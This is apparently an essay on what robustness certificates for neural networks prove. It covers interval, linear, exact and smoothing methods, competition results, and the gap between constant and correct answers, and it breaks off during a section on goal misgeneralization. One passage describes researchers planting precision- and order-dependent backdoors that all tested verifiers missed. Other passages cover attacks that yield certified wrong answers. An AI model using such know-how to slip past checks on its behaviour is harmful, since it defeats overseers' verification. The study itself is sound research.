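# What Robustness Certificates Show, and Do Not Show, About a Neural Network's Goals

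## What a local robustness certificate proves, and how one is made

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one chosen input. Typically, the input is a photograph, the answer is a label such as "car", and the distance is so small that a person could not tell the photograph from the other images the proof covers. Researchers in machine learning and software verification have produced such proofs for trained networks for about a decade, mostly for image classifiers. Since 2020, a yearly competition has measured how well their programs do this.

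For this purpose, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The function is made up of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear step, most often the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights, and the function does not change afterward. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) writes such a function as a short program without loops.

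Researchers became interested in proofs about these functions because small, carefully chosen changes to an image, too faint for a person to notice, can make a network change its answer, often with high confidence. The altered images are called adversarial examples, and an attacker can find them with the same gradient descent that trains networks. Early defences did badly against them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace a cycle in which single-step attacks led to adversarial training (training on attacked images), followed by multi-step attacks, then a defence called defensive distillation, and then attacks that broke it too. A certificate avoids this cycle by proving that no change within some distance will alter the network's answer, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one.

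Local robustness certificates don't mention goals, but some earlier writers on AI risk hoped for proofs that a system's aims were the ones its designers intended. They wanted proofs because a test shows only how a system behaved on the cases someone tried, whereas a proof covers every case in its scope. Researchers did eventually prove properties of trained networks, but the property they most often proved was local robustness, partly because it needs almost no specification, meaning a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Proving a sorting program correct requires a definition of sorting, but proving that an image classifier is locally robust doesn't require a definition of what a car looks like. The network's own answer at the chosen input becomes the standard for nearby inputs, even if that answer is wrong. The field now has many theorems about real networks, but they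 mostly concern local robustness rather than goals.

### The formal statement

Write f for the network, fᵢ(x) for the score it gives class i on input x, and d for a distance between inputs. A certificate of radius ε at x is a proof that

for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)

where argmaxᵢ picks out the class with the highest score. The set of all such x′ is the certified ball.

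Most certificates use one of two distances. The maximum distance (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number in the input. The Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If only two numbers change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the maximum distance is 0.4 and the Euclidean distance is 0.5. Computers store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so radii for images are usually written as fractions such as 8/255, which means eight of those steps.

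Even a ball that small contains far too many images to test them all. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. If each number can move by up to eight steps either way, the ball contains up to 17^3,072 images, a count with nearly 3,800 digits.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the statement, and it returns true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. A program that only searches for adversarial examples, and reports "robust" when it finds none, is complete, because it will find none where none exist. It is not sound, because it can miss an adversarial example that does exist, so it can't guarantee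 robustness. Certificates need soundness, but many tools give up some completeness because the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The main methods are easiest to see on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
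y = h1 − h2

The network answers A if y is above 0 and B otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5), h1 is 1.5, h2 is 0.5, and y is 1, so the answer is A. The problem is to find how large ε can be before moving each input by at most ε can change the answer.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It replaces every number in the calculation with a range and pushes the ranges forward. Here x1 lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x2 between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. Their sum is therefore at least 1.5 − 2ε, and their difference at most 0.5 + 2ε. The smallest y could be is the smallest h1 minus the largest h2:

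y ≥ (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε

This stays above zero as long as ε is below 0.25. So interval bounds certify any radius short of 0.25.

The true radius is 0.5, twice as large. While both sums are positive, the ReLUs leave them unchanged, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. Only x2 matters, and it has to fall by 0.5 before y reaches zero at (1, 0). At (1, −0.1), y is −0.2 and the answer is B.

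The interval method loses half the radius because it treats the ranges of h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on x1. h1 reaches its minimum only when x1 is 1 − ε, and h2 reaches its maximum only when x1 is 1 + ε. No single input has both values, but the method's bounds still allow for that combination. Szász and colleagues call this the dependency problem. The resulting certificate is valid, but its radius is smaller than it could be. In a deep network, the bounds get looser with each layer and often end up proving nothing.

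Linear bounds repair much of this by carrying formulas forward instead of ranges. For ε up to 0.25 the difference x1 − x2 cannot go negative, so both ReLUs are certain to be on, the formula for y collapses to 2·x2, and the bound becomes 1 − 2ε, which is exact. Beyond 0.25 the second ReLU might be on or off, and a formula cannot express a bend. The method therefore replaces the bend with a straight line that lies on or above it. Take ε = 0.4. Then x1 − x2 runs from −0.3 to 1.3, and the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range gives

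h2 ≤ 0.8125·(x1 − x2 + 0.3)

Substituting this into y and collecting terms gives y ≥ 0.1875·x1 + 1.8125·x2 − 0.24375. At the worst corner of the box, where x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.05, which is positive, so linear bounds certify ε = 0.4. For general ε above 0.25, the lower bound is 1.25 − 3ε, so the method certifies ε only up to about 0.417.

In the summer-school lectures *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Urban (2024) works through a slightly larger example that supports the same conclusion. With two inputs free to vary between 0 and 1, interval bounds put one output between 0 and 10 and the other between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which output is larger. Writing each neuron as a formula in the inputs narrows the ranges to between 2 and 8 and between −1 and 1, which proves that the first output is always larger. This simple method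 fails when one more layer is added, because an undecided ReLU can't be written as a single linear formula. Separating the outputs then requires the sloping line, which Urban applies using a method called DeepPoly.

Exact methods close any remaining gap by treating the undecided neurons case by case. The toy network has only one. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2·x2, which is at least 1 − 2ε. If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 1.5 − 2ε. Both lower bounds are positive for every ε below 0.5, so the proof reaches the true radius. This method, called branch and bound, splits the problem, computes a quick bound for each part, and splits again only where that bound fails. Reluplex, a 2017 solver for ReLU networks, instead represents the network as a set of constraints, adds the requirement that the answer change, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. It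 delays deciding whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as it can. If no such input exists, the answer is proved not to change. Exact methods scale poorly because n undecided neurons can mean 2ⁿ cases, and an image network may have many thousands of them.

Another approach uses a Lipschitz bound, a cap on how fast the output can change, instead of tracking individual neurons. If y changes by at most L for each unit of distance, a margin of 1 cannot vanish within a distance of 1/L. People usually get L by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds. Under the maximum distance, each of the toy network's two steps can double a change, so L is 4 and the certified radius is 0.25, no better than with intervals. Under the Euclidean distance, each step stretches a change by at most √2, so L is 2 and the radius is 0.5, which happens to be exact. On deep networks the product tends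 to be far too large unless training has kept it down, so people who use this method mostly build the bound into training. Some versions also let the network abstain near the boundary between classes, so that the property holds everywhere and not just around chosen inputs. Cullen and colleagues report that Lipschitz methods can run ten times faster than the sampling method described next, but suit fewer kinds of network and often certify smaller radii.

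### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing proves something about a different classifier. Starting from the network f, it builds a smoothed classifier g: to answer on input x, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x many times over, run f on each noisy copy, and return the class that comes up most often. Moving x a short distance shifts the cloud of noisy copies a short distance, and there is a limit to how much probability a shifted Gaussian cloud can take from one class and give to another. That limit yields a radius, in Euclidean distance:

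r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, pB is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5, at least 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "car", and no other class has more than 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A change of that size could alter every one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about three steps out of 255, or a single number by about 163 steps. If the bounds were 99% and 1%, the radius would be 1.16.

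The toy network answers A exactly when x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive. If noise with σ = 0.25 is added to the input (1, 0.5), x2 stays positive unless the noise falls two standard deviations below zero, so pA is about 97.7% (the other condition almost never fails). Φ⁻¹(pA) is then 2, so r is 0.5, which is the true distance to the boundary. The two match because the formula gives the radius for the worst possible arrangement of classes, a straight boundary, and the boundary near this input is straight.

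A big practical advantage of smoothing is that it treats f as a black box and works with almost any architecture. However, each answer takes a large number of runs, although they can go in parallel. The probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. Sampling also caps the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all agree, the highest pA one can claim at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Raising σ increases this limit but obscures the image with noise. The theorem applies to g, so anyone who certifies g and then deploys f to save computation has no certificate for the deployed model.

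### How far the proofs reach today

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent results for verifiers that work by bounds and search. Each tool receives thousands of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The second-place tool, which two researchers made in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108 instances with no wrong results. The competition had eleven teams and 24 main-track benchmarks, up from eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the previous edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural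 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Verification tools have become faster on old problems. One benchmark has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that issue turn advisories to aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify them, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances within a time limit of under two minutes each.

The 94% rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who propose benchmarks pick the instances, and many instances concern properties other than local robustness. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and inputs of about 150,000 numbers, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. But some of those instances let only a single pixel change, which probably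 leaves most neurons fixed on or off. The competition's transformers, which share their basic architecture with current language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their makers shrank them to give verifiers a chance, and at a radius of 1/255 the winner proved 123 of 200 instances. A lower-placed tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That may be a real advance, but ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and the proposers had already removed the images on which they could find an attack, so an unsound tool would have been hard to detect here.

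Even when a verification algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. The competition's organizers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a right one, and they include a benchmark with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN incurred one penalty on that benchmark, and eight of the thirteen tools incurred at least one penalty in the competition. Not all of these penalties were for false proofs. The worst total, 955, came mostly from a bug in how one tool wrote out its counterexamples. Because of these errors, the organizers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

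The number of instances settled measures how well a verifier performs. The usual measure for a network is certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that the network answers correctly and has a certificate for at a given radius. The competition report includes figures for six networks that one participant trained specifically to be certifiable, using what he describes as state-of-the-art methods. On CIFAR-10 at a maximum distance of 2/255, the better network answers 83.54% of test images correctly and has certificates for 66.04%. Both CIFAR-10 networks trained for 8/255 answer fewer than 58% of unaltered images correctly, and the better certified accuracy is 35.49%. On TinyImageNet, a cut-down, 200-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection, the best certified accuracy at just 1/255 is 28.35%, from a network that answers 41.89% of unaltered images correctly. Training for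 certificates lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The VGG16 result gives no comparable figure for full ImageNet, because it covers only 18 chosen instances and not a whole test set.

Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on the share of images a network classifies both correctly and robustly, because a timeout counts as a failure. A wider version of the 2/255 network has higher accuracy on unaltered images (85.37%) and lower certified accuracy (60.28%), but the verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of the test images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. The true share is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower one, so we don't know which is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out.

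### The network on paper and the network in the machine

Everything so far treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In double precision (64-bit), 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ computed from left to right is 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the sum is 1. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and can vary from run to run.

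Good verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but Szász and colleagues argue that this solves the wrong problem, since it yields correct bounds on the real-number network and not on the one that actually runs. To show that the difference can matter, they added neurons to a small classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to resist changes up to a maximum distance of 0.1. The simplest of these neurons computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is just large enough that adding 1 leaves it unchanged at a given precision. The result is 0 at that precision and 1 at a higher one, and they connected it to a mechanism that scrambles the network's answers. One version of the network gets 98.11% of test digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

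Other versions behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. One of them, run on a graphics processor with the widely used PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

The team then ran ten verifier configurations on these networks, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner. All ten missed the precision-dependent backdoor and the hardest of the order-dependent ones. The second miss deserves less weight, because none of the eight environments the team tried triggered that backdoor. All ten caught the easiest order-dependent backdoor, and four caught the middle one. The team attributes those four detections to luck, because the bounds were wide and happened to include the bad output.

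A saboteur who knew the target machine produced these failures, and the experiment does not suggest that ordinary training would. In a network without such neurons, rounding typically shifts the scores by tiny amounts, which can change an answer only where two scores nearly tie. The competition runs into these cases. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Under the 2026 rules, each counterexample is checked against the exact input limits, using one fixed version of one software library. The organizers concede that the verdict still depends on the implementation when an input sits almost on the boundary.

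Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the one that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is intractable in general. Another option, for networks that can run in it, is fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

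## The same answer is not the right answer

Suppose the verifier has no bugs and the network runs in exactly the arithmetic that the proof assumed. A certificate at x then establishes that the network gives one answer throughout the certified ball. People who hear "certified" usually take it to mean more than that, and it is worth writing out how much more. Let f(x) be the network's answer and O(x) the oracle label, meaning the answer a careful human judge would give. There are three claims:

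- Constancy: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball.
- Correctness at the centre: f(x) = O(x).
- Correctness throughout: f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ in the ball.

A certificate proves only that the network's answer stays the same across the ball. Showing that the answer is correct at the centre also requires the true label of x, which no verifier can supply. Showing that it is correct throughout the ball requires a further premise, that the true label also stays the same there. Given all of these, f(x′) = f(x) = O(x) = O(x′) for every x′ in the ball. The last premise is necessary because, if the network is right at x and the true label changes at even one x′ in the ball, the network's unchanged answer is wrong at x′.

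The two-input network from the previous section answers A at (1, 0.5), and linear bounds certify a maximum distance of 0.4, a box in which x2 runs from 0.1 to 0.9. If the true label is A whenever x2 is positive, the network is right everywhere in the box. If the true label is A only when x2 exceeds 0.2, the network is right at the centre and wrong at (1, 0.1). If the cut-off is 0.6, the network is wrong at the centre. The proof is the same in all three cases because it doesn't use the true label.

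### A network that never changes its answer

The extreme case is a classifier that returns "car" for every input. Its answer is constant around every point at every radius, and interval bounds are enough to prove it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this classifier to argue that robustness has to be judged together with accuracy and with sensitivity to changes that matter. Cullen and colleagues give a version for randomized smoothing, in which a classifier ignores its input and picks one fixed class with probability 0.75. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives it a radius of about 0.34 around every input, whether a photograph of a car, a photograph of a cat or static.

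Certified accuracy exposes the constant classifier because it counts only inputs that the network also classifies correctly. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so a constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. This works less well when one class is much more common than the others. If 95% of the scans in a medical test set come from healthy patients, a network that always answers "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 95%, even at a radius large enough to turn one patient's scan into another's.

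A network that looks good can still have a milder version of the same fault. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, small grey images whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Nearly all of its pixels are close to one end or the other, so a classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white is very robust. Changes of almost 0.5 per pixel rarely alter the rounded image. But Jacobsen and colleagues made pairs of images that people read as different digits, such as a one and a four, and that become identical after rounding, so the classifier cannot distinguish them.

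They also built a synthetic task in which points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must say which one. Their classifier ignores ten of the 500 coordinates and still gets nearly 100% on test data. But changing only the ignored coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. A certificate won't expose a flaw like this, because ignoring part of the input makes it easier to prove that the output stays the same.

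An MNIST network certified at radius 0.5 around every image is useless as a classifier, because it must give every image the same label. Changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform mid-grey, so every ball of radius 0.5 contains the same grey image. If a network is certified at this radius around two images, it must give both of them the label it gives the grey image. Researchers had reported MNIST networks with high robustness at radii of 0.3 and 0.4.

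### Certificates around wrong answers

Papers on certification often describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues argue that it is the distance to the nearest input on which the network's answer changes. The two descriptions agree only if the starting input is clean and the network classifies it correctly. Researchers can check this on a labelled test set, but the operator of a deployed system usually can't. If an attacker has already altered the input and the network gets it wrong, the radius may be the distance back to the right answer, or to a different wrong one. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

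The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition, and it would matter little if certified wrong answers were rare and had tiny radii. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can produce wrong answers with large certified radii. The attack altered images so that a person would still see the original object but a smoothed classifier would certify the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than natural images at all four noise levels tried (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5). On ImageNet, the altered images had about the same average radius as natural images at the lowest noise level and smaller ones at the other two (0.64 against 1.04 at σ = 1).

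The alterations in that work looked natural but were large as measured by distance. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) found that much smaller, barely noticeable changes to ImageNet images also produced wrong answers with certificates, and the radii often matched or exceeded those of the original images. Making the network certify one particular wrong class was harder, and a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it resisted the attack best.

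Neither team found a false certificate, and both say so. Two certified balls with different answers cannot overlap, so if the original image has radius r₁ and the altered one r₂, the two images are more than r₁ + r₂ apart, and the altered image is always outside the original's certified ball. Small changes across the whole image can add up to that distance. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 numbers, and changing each by two steps out of 255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 3. The natural ImageNet images in the experiments of Ghiasi and colleagues had average radii between 0.3 and 1.04.

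If an operator knows that an attacker could have moved a certified input by at most ε, and the certificate's radius is at least ε, they can still conclude that the network would have given the same answer to the original input, though that answer may still be wrong. Without a known limit on the attacker, the operator has only the size of the radius as a hint about whether the input was attacked. Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory supports the idea that attacked inputs might get smaller certificates because they tend to lie near a boundary between classes. The CIFAR-10 results go against it, although those images were designed to get large certificates and may not resemble ordinary attacks. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate.

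### When the right answer changes inside the ball

All the wrong answers so far were wrong at the centre of the ball, so a correct label for the input would have revealed them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied networks that are right at the centre and provably wrong nearby. They call an input an invariance adversarial example if it lies within ε of a correctly classified input and people give it a different label, but the network gives it the same one. With an ordinary adversarial example, the network's answer changes and the label people give does not.

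The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image set on which anyone had trained networks to resist large changes. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched the training images of other digits for a close match, trying small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then moved each pixel value in the test digit toward the match by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits, trying to make each one look like a different digit.

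Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label that differed from the original. The unaltered digits were a check on the labellers, who agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 and by more than 90% on the other two. At 0.3, the program changed the human label for 21% of digits and the hand-editor for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

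The team then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 examples that the program made, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time, so the proofs held up. It matched the human labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made examples, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

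These last figures follow almost directly from the certificate. If an alteration changes people's answer but cannot change the network's, the network is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore roughly the share of images where people's answer stayed the same, which is 100 − 37 = 63% for the program and 100 − 88 = 12% for the hand-editor. The experiment mainly shows that a careful search of the ball of radius 0.4 around an MNIST digit nearly always finds a different digit. This depends on the digits and the distance, so it applies to every network certified at that radius.

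Tramèr and colleagues say that training for robustness makes a network worse than an ordinary one on such images. On the images altered at a radius of 0.4 whose human label had changed, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Networks trained to resist changes agreed with people between 8% and 27% of the time, and agreement fell as the training radius grew. These percentages are based on a few dozen images. In the earlier experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, which used the same method at a radius of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on none of the images whose label had changed, no better than the robust networks. How much worse the robust networks do therefore seems to depend on which undefended network they are compared with.

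Certified accuracy can be high despite all this because test digits are unusually tidy: centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. The true class z is +1 or −1. One feature, x1, is always z/2, and people label by its sign. A second feature, x2, is +1 or −1 and in general agrees with z barely more than half the time. Cleaning the data happens to raise this to about 99% in the collected examples. A classifier that answers with the sign of x2 can't be flipped by any change smaller than 1, so its certified accuracy is about 99% at radius 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 in x1 flips the true label, so every certified ball contains inputs that the classifier gets wrong. On uncleaned data, it does little better than chance. MNIST has a similar feature. No one would define an 8 by its number of bright pixels, but that number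 predicts the digit fairly well, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

### Why a better distance is not an easy fix

One response is to replace the maximum and Euclidean distances with one that tracks what people see. This is attractive because changes that look very different can have the same Euclidean size. In one goldfinch photograph, replacing the bird with a pineapple and adding faint random noise are both changes of size 19. A network that keeps its answer for every change of that size will label the pineapple a goldfinch. To label it correctly, the network must give a different answer for some changes of size 19, and Euclidean distance alone isn't enough to tell which.

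Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect replacement distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any input, every other input of the same class is closer than any input of a different class. Anyone with such a distance could take one labelled example from each class and give each new input the label of the nearest example. The nearest example would always be from the right class, so every input would be classified correctly. In the other direction, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two inputs as 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 otherwise, and this distance is aligned.

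The lemma doesn't make distance-based certificates hopeless, though it is sometimes read that way. It concerns a distance that sorts all pairs of inputs correctly, however far apart they are. Being correct within a ball requires much less. If ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label, then the label stays the same within the ball as long as ε is below ε*(x), and a crude distance is enough. But a radius this small leaves out many harmless changes, such as slightly larger amounts of noise, and the network may fail on those. A larger ε covers more of them but can also include changes that alter the meaning, and the best compromise differs from one input to the next.

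### Smaller radii, and the opposite mistake

The standard radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is far smaller than a maximum change of 0.4 on MNIST. In 2020 the known cases of changed labels on CIFAR-10 involved changes of 25/255 or 32/255, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found evidence that labels can also change at 8/255. They trained a network that kept 74% accuracy under a strong set of attacks at that radius, a record at the time, and then showed people the attacked images that had fooled it. From this small study they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so human accuracy would level off near 90%. In one case people no longer saw a horse in a picture labelled "horse". A good part of the network's 26% failure rate may therefore come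 from images whose labels no longer fit.

This evidence bears less directly on certificates than the MNIST experiment does, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked at images on which their network had changed its answer, which a certificate rules out. But if people see something other than a horse in an image within 8/255 of a horse photograph, then any network that classifies the photograph correctly and has a certificate of that radius is wrong on the altered image. The study also probably undercounts such images, because its attack was designed to find images that fool a network, and a search for images that change what people see would likely find more.

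The mismatch also produces errors in the other direction, where a verifier refuses a certificate because of a change of answer that a person would accept. An MNIST digit may look like both a 0 and a 6, and a network that switches between the two under a small change has arguably made no mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. They checked its counterexamples by hand for one small MNIST network and one small CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 0.03. They judged the network's answer reasonable in 79 of 695 MNIST counterexamples, or 11% by their counts (their text gives 12.86%), and in 35 of 615 CIFAR-10 counterexamples, or just under 6%.

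They then relaxed the property to allow any label that about 30% of a panel of nine other networks gave to the original image, rather than requiring the answer to stay the same. This raised the number of certificates for the MNIST network from 294 to 307 out of roughly 1,000 images. The gain is small, and 13 of the 48 MNIST counterexamples that the panel excused were genuine errors by the network. The change is still instructive because the new property refers to something outside the network being checked, a set of acceptable answers. The value of the proof therefore depends on how well the panel chose that set.

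### The error that certified accuracy does bound

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the usual certificates, which measure changes with ℓp distances, a family that includes the maximum and the Euclidean. They describe resistance to small changes as a minimal requirement for using a network safely where security is critical, and they value certificates for ending the cycle of attack and defence. Nothing in the experiments above contradicts this. A network whose answer flips when a picture changes imperceptibly has failed at something basic. Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete guarantee can still improve security, but they worry that users will take it for a complete one and drop other precautions. That worry is about how people read certificates, not about what the theorems establish.

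With labelled test data, the defenders can also claim more than constancy. Let CA be the certified accuracy at radius ε, and let q be the share of test inputs whose ball contains an input with a different true label. An input can have a wrong answer somewhere in its ball only if it is missing from the certified-and-correct group or if its true label changes inside the ball. So:

share of test inputs with at least one wrong answer within ε ≤ (1 − CA) + q

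If the radius is small enough that q is zero, the bound is 1 − CA. The best CIFAR-10 network in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. If no picture's true label changes within that distance, then at most 33.96% of the test pictures have any wrong answer within it, counting those the network gets wrong from the start. The test set has 10,000 pictures, so the figure for new pictures gathered in the same way should be within about one percentage point of this, assuming that the test labels are correct.

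At larger radii, the usefulness of the bound depends on q. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the previous section, 35.49%, gives a bound of 64.5% if q is zero and 74.5% if q is 10%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that q is roughly 10% for attacked images. For the MNIST network at 0.4, certified accuracy is 87% and q is near 88%, judging by the hand-edited digits. The bound is then 13% plus about 88%, which is more than 100% and therefore uninformative.

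No verifier computes q. People can only estimate it by looking at altered inputs, and a search that finds no changed label doesn't prove that none exists. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a q close to zero is plausible, since the changes are a quarter the size of the 8/255 changes at which the problem appeared. But the guarantee of correctness combines a theorem about the network with a judgement about what people would see, so it can't be more certain than that judgement.

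## What a network's goal is, and why its behaviour on chosen inputs leaves it open

A guarantee that a network answers correctly does not show what the network is trying to achieve, if it is trying to achieve anything. A system can act correctly in every situation on a list and still go wrong in a new one, because its aim led to the same actions as the designers' aim only in the listed situations. How much a certificate shows about a network's goal depends on what "goal" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

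### Three senses of "goal"

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to pursue, so the evidence for it is what they say and write down. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The designers therefore also write a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the program might do or bring about. This function is an imperfect record of what they want because they check it only in the situations they think of, and no measurement of the network can show what they want in the others.

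A system's behavioural objective is the aim that best explains what it does, including in new situations. The most useful evidence for it is the system's behaviour in situations where two candidate aims call for different actions. Shah, Varma and colleagues use a similar notion in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and they note that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour in one setting.

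In the remaining sense, a goal is an aim represented inside the network, such as a score that it gives to outcomes and uses to make choices. To show that a network has such an aim, an investigator would need to find the score and show that altering it changes what the system steers towards. Audits that look for hidden objectives attempt something similar. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because a table that lists which way to turn for the cheese at every square of a maze has a behavioural objective (reach the cheese) but represents no aim. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it.

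Some networks may have no goal worth the name, even in the behavioural sense. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this with a test that Orseau and others had proposed in 2018, which compares two kinds of explanation for an observed path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R)
p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d)

In the agent explanation, the system is pursuing some reward function R, and the path's probability is averaged over all candidate rewards, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand (η). In the device explanation, the system is a fixed table from observations to actions, and the probability is averaged over tables. The system counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the agent explanation.

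Langosco and colleagues tried the test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, rather than paths from a trained network. A path that heads straight for the goal got a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent, and so did a path that heads straight for the goal's former location. A path that wanders at random until it happens on a memorized route got about 7%. The test therefore separates incompetence from competence at the wrong thing, at least when both are this clear-cut. The researchers concede that for large environments the calculation is intractable and sensible prior weights are hard to choose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition of goal misgeneralization built on this test requires low reward but doesn't define "low".

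Most networks with robustness certificates label single photographs. Their outputs don't affect their next input, so the test has no path to score, and it isn't clear that saying such a network has a goal adds anything to saying it tends to give certain labels. Asking about goals is more meaningful for networks whose actions affect their later inputs, so the rest of the argument uses those.

### Many rewards fit one policy

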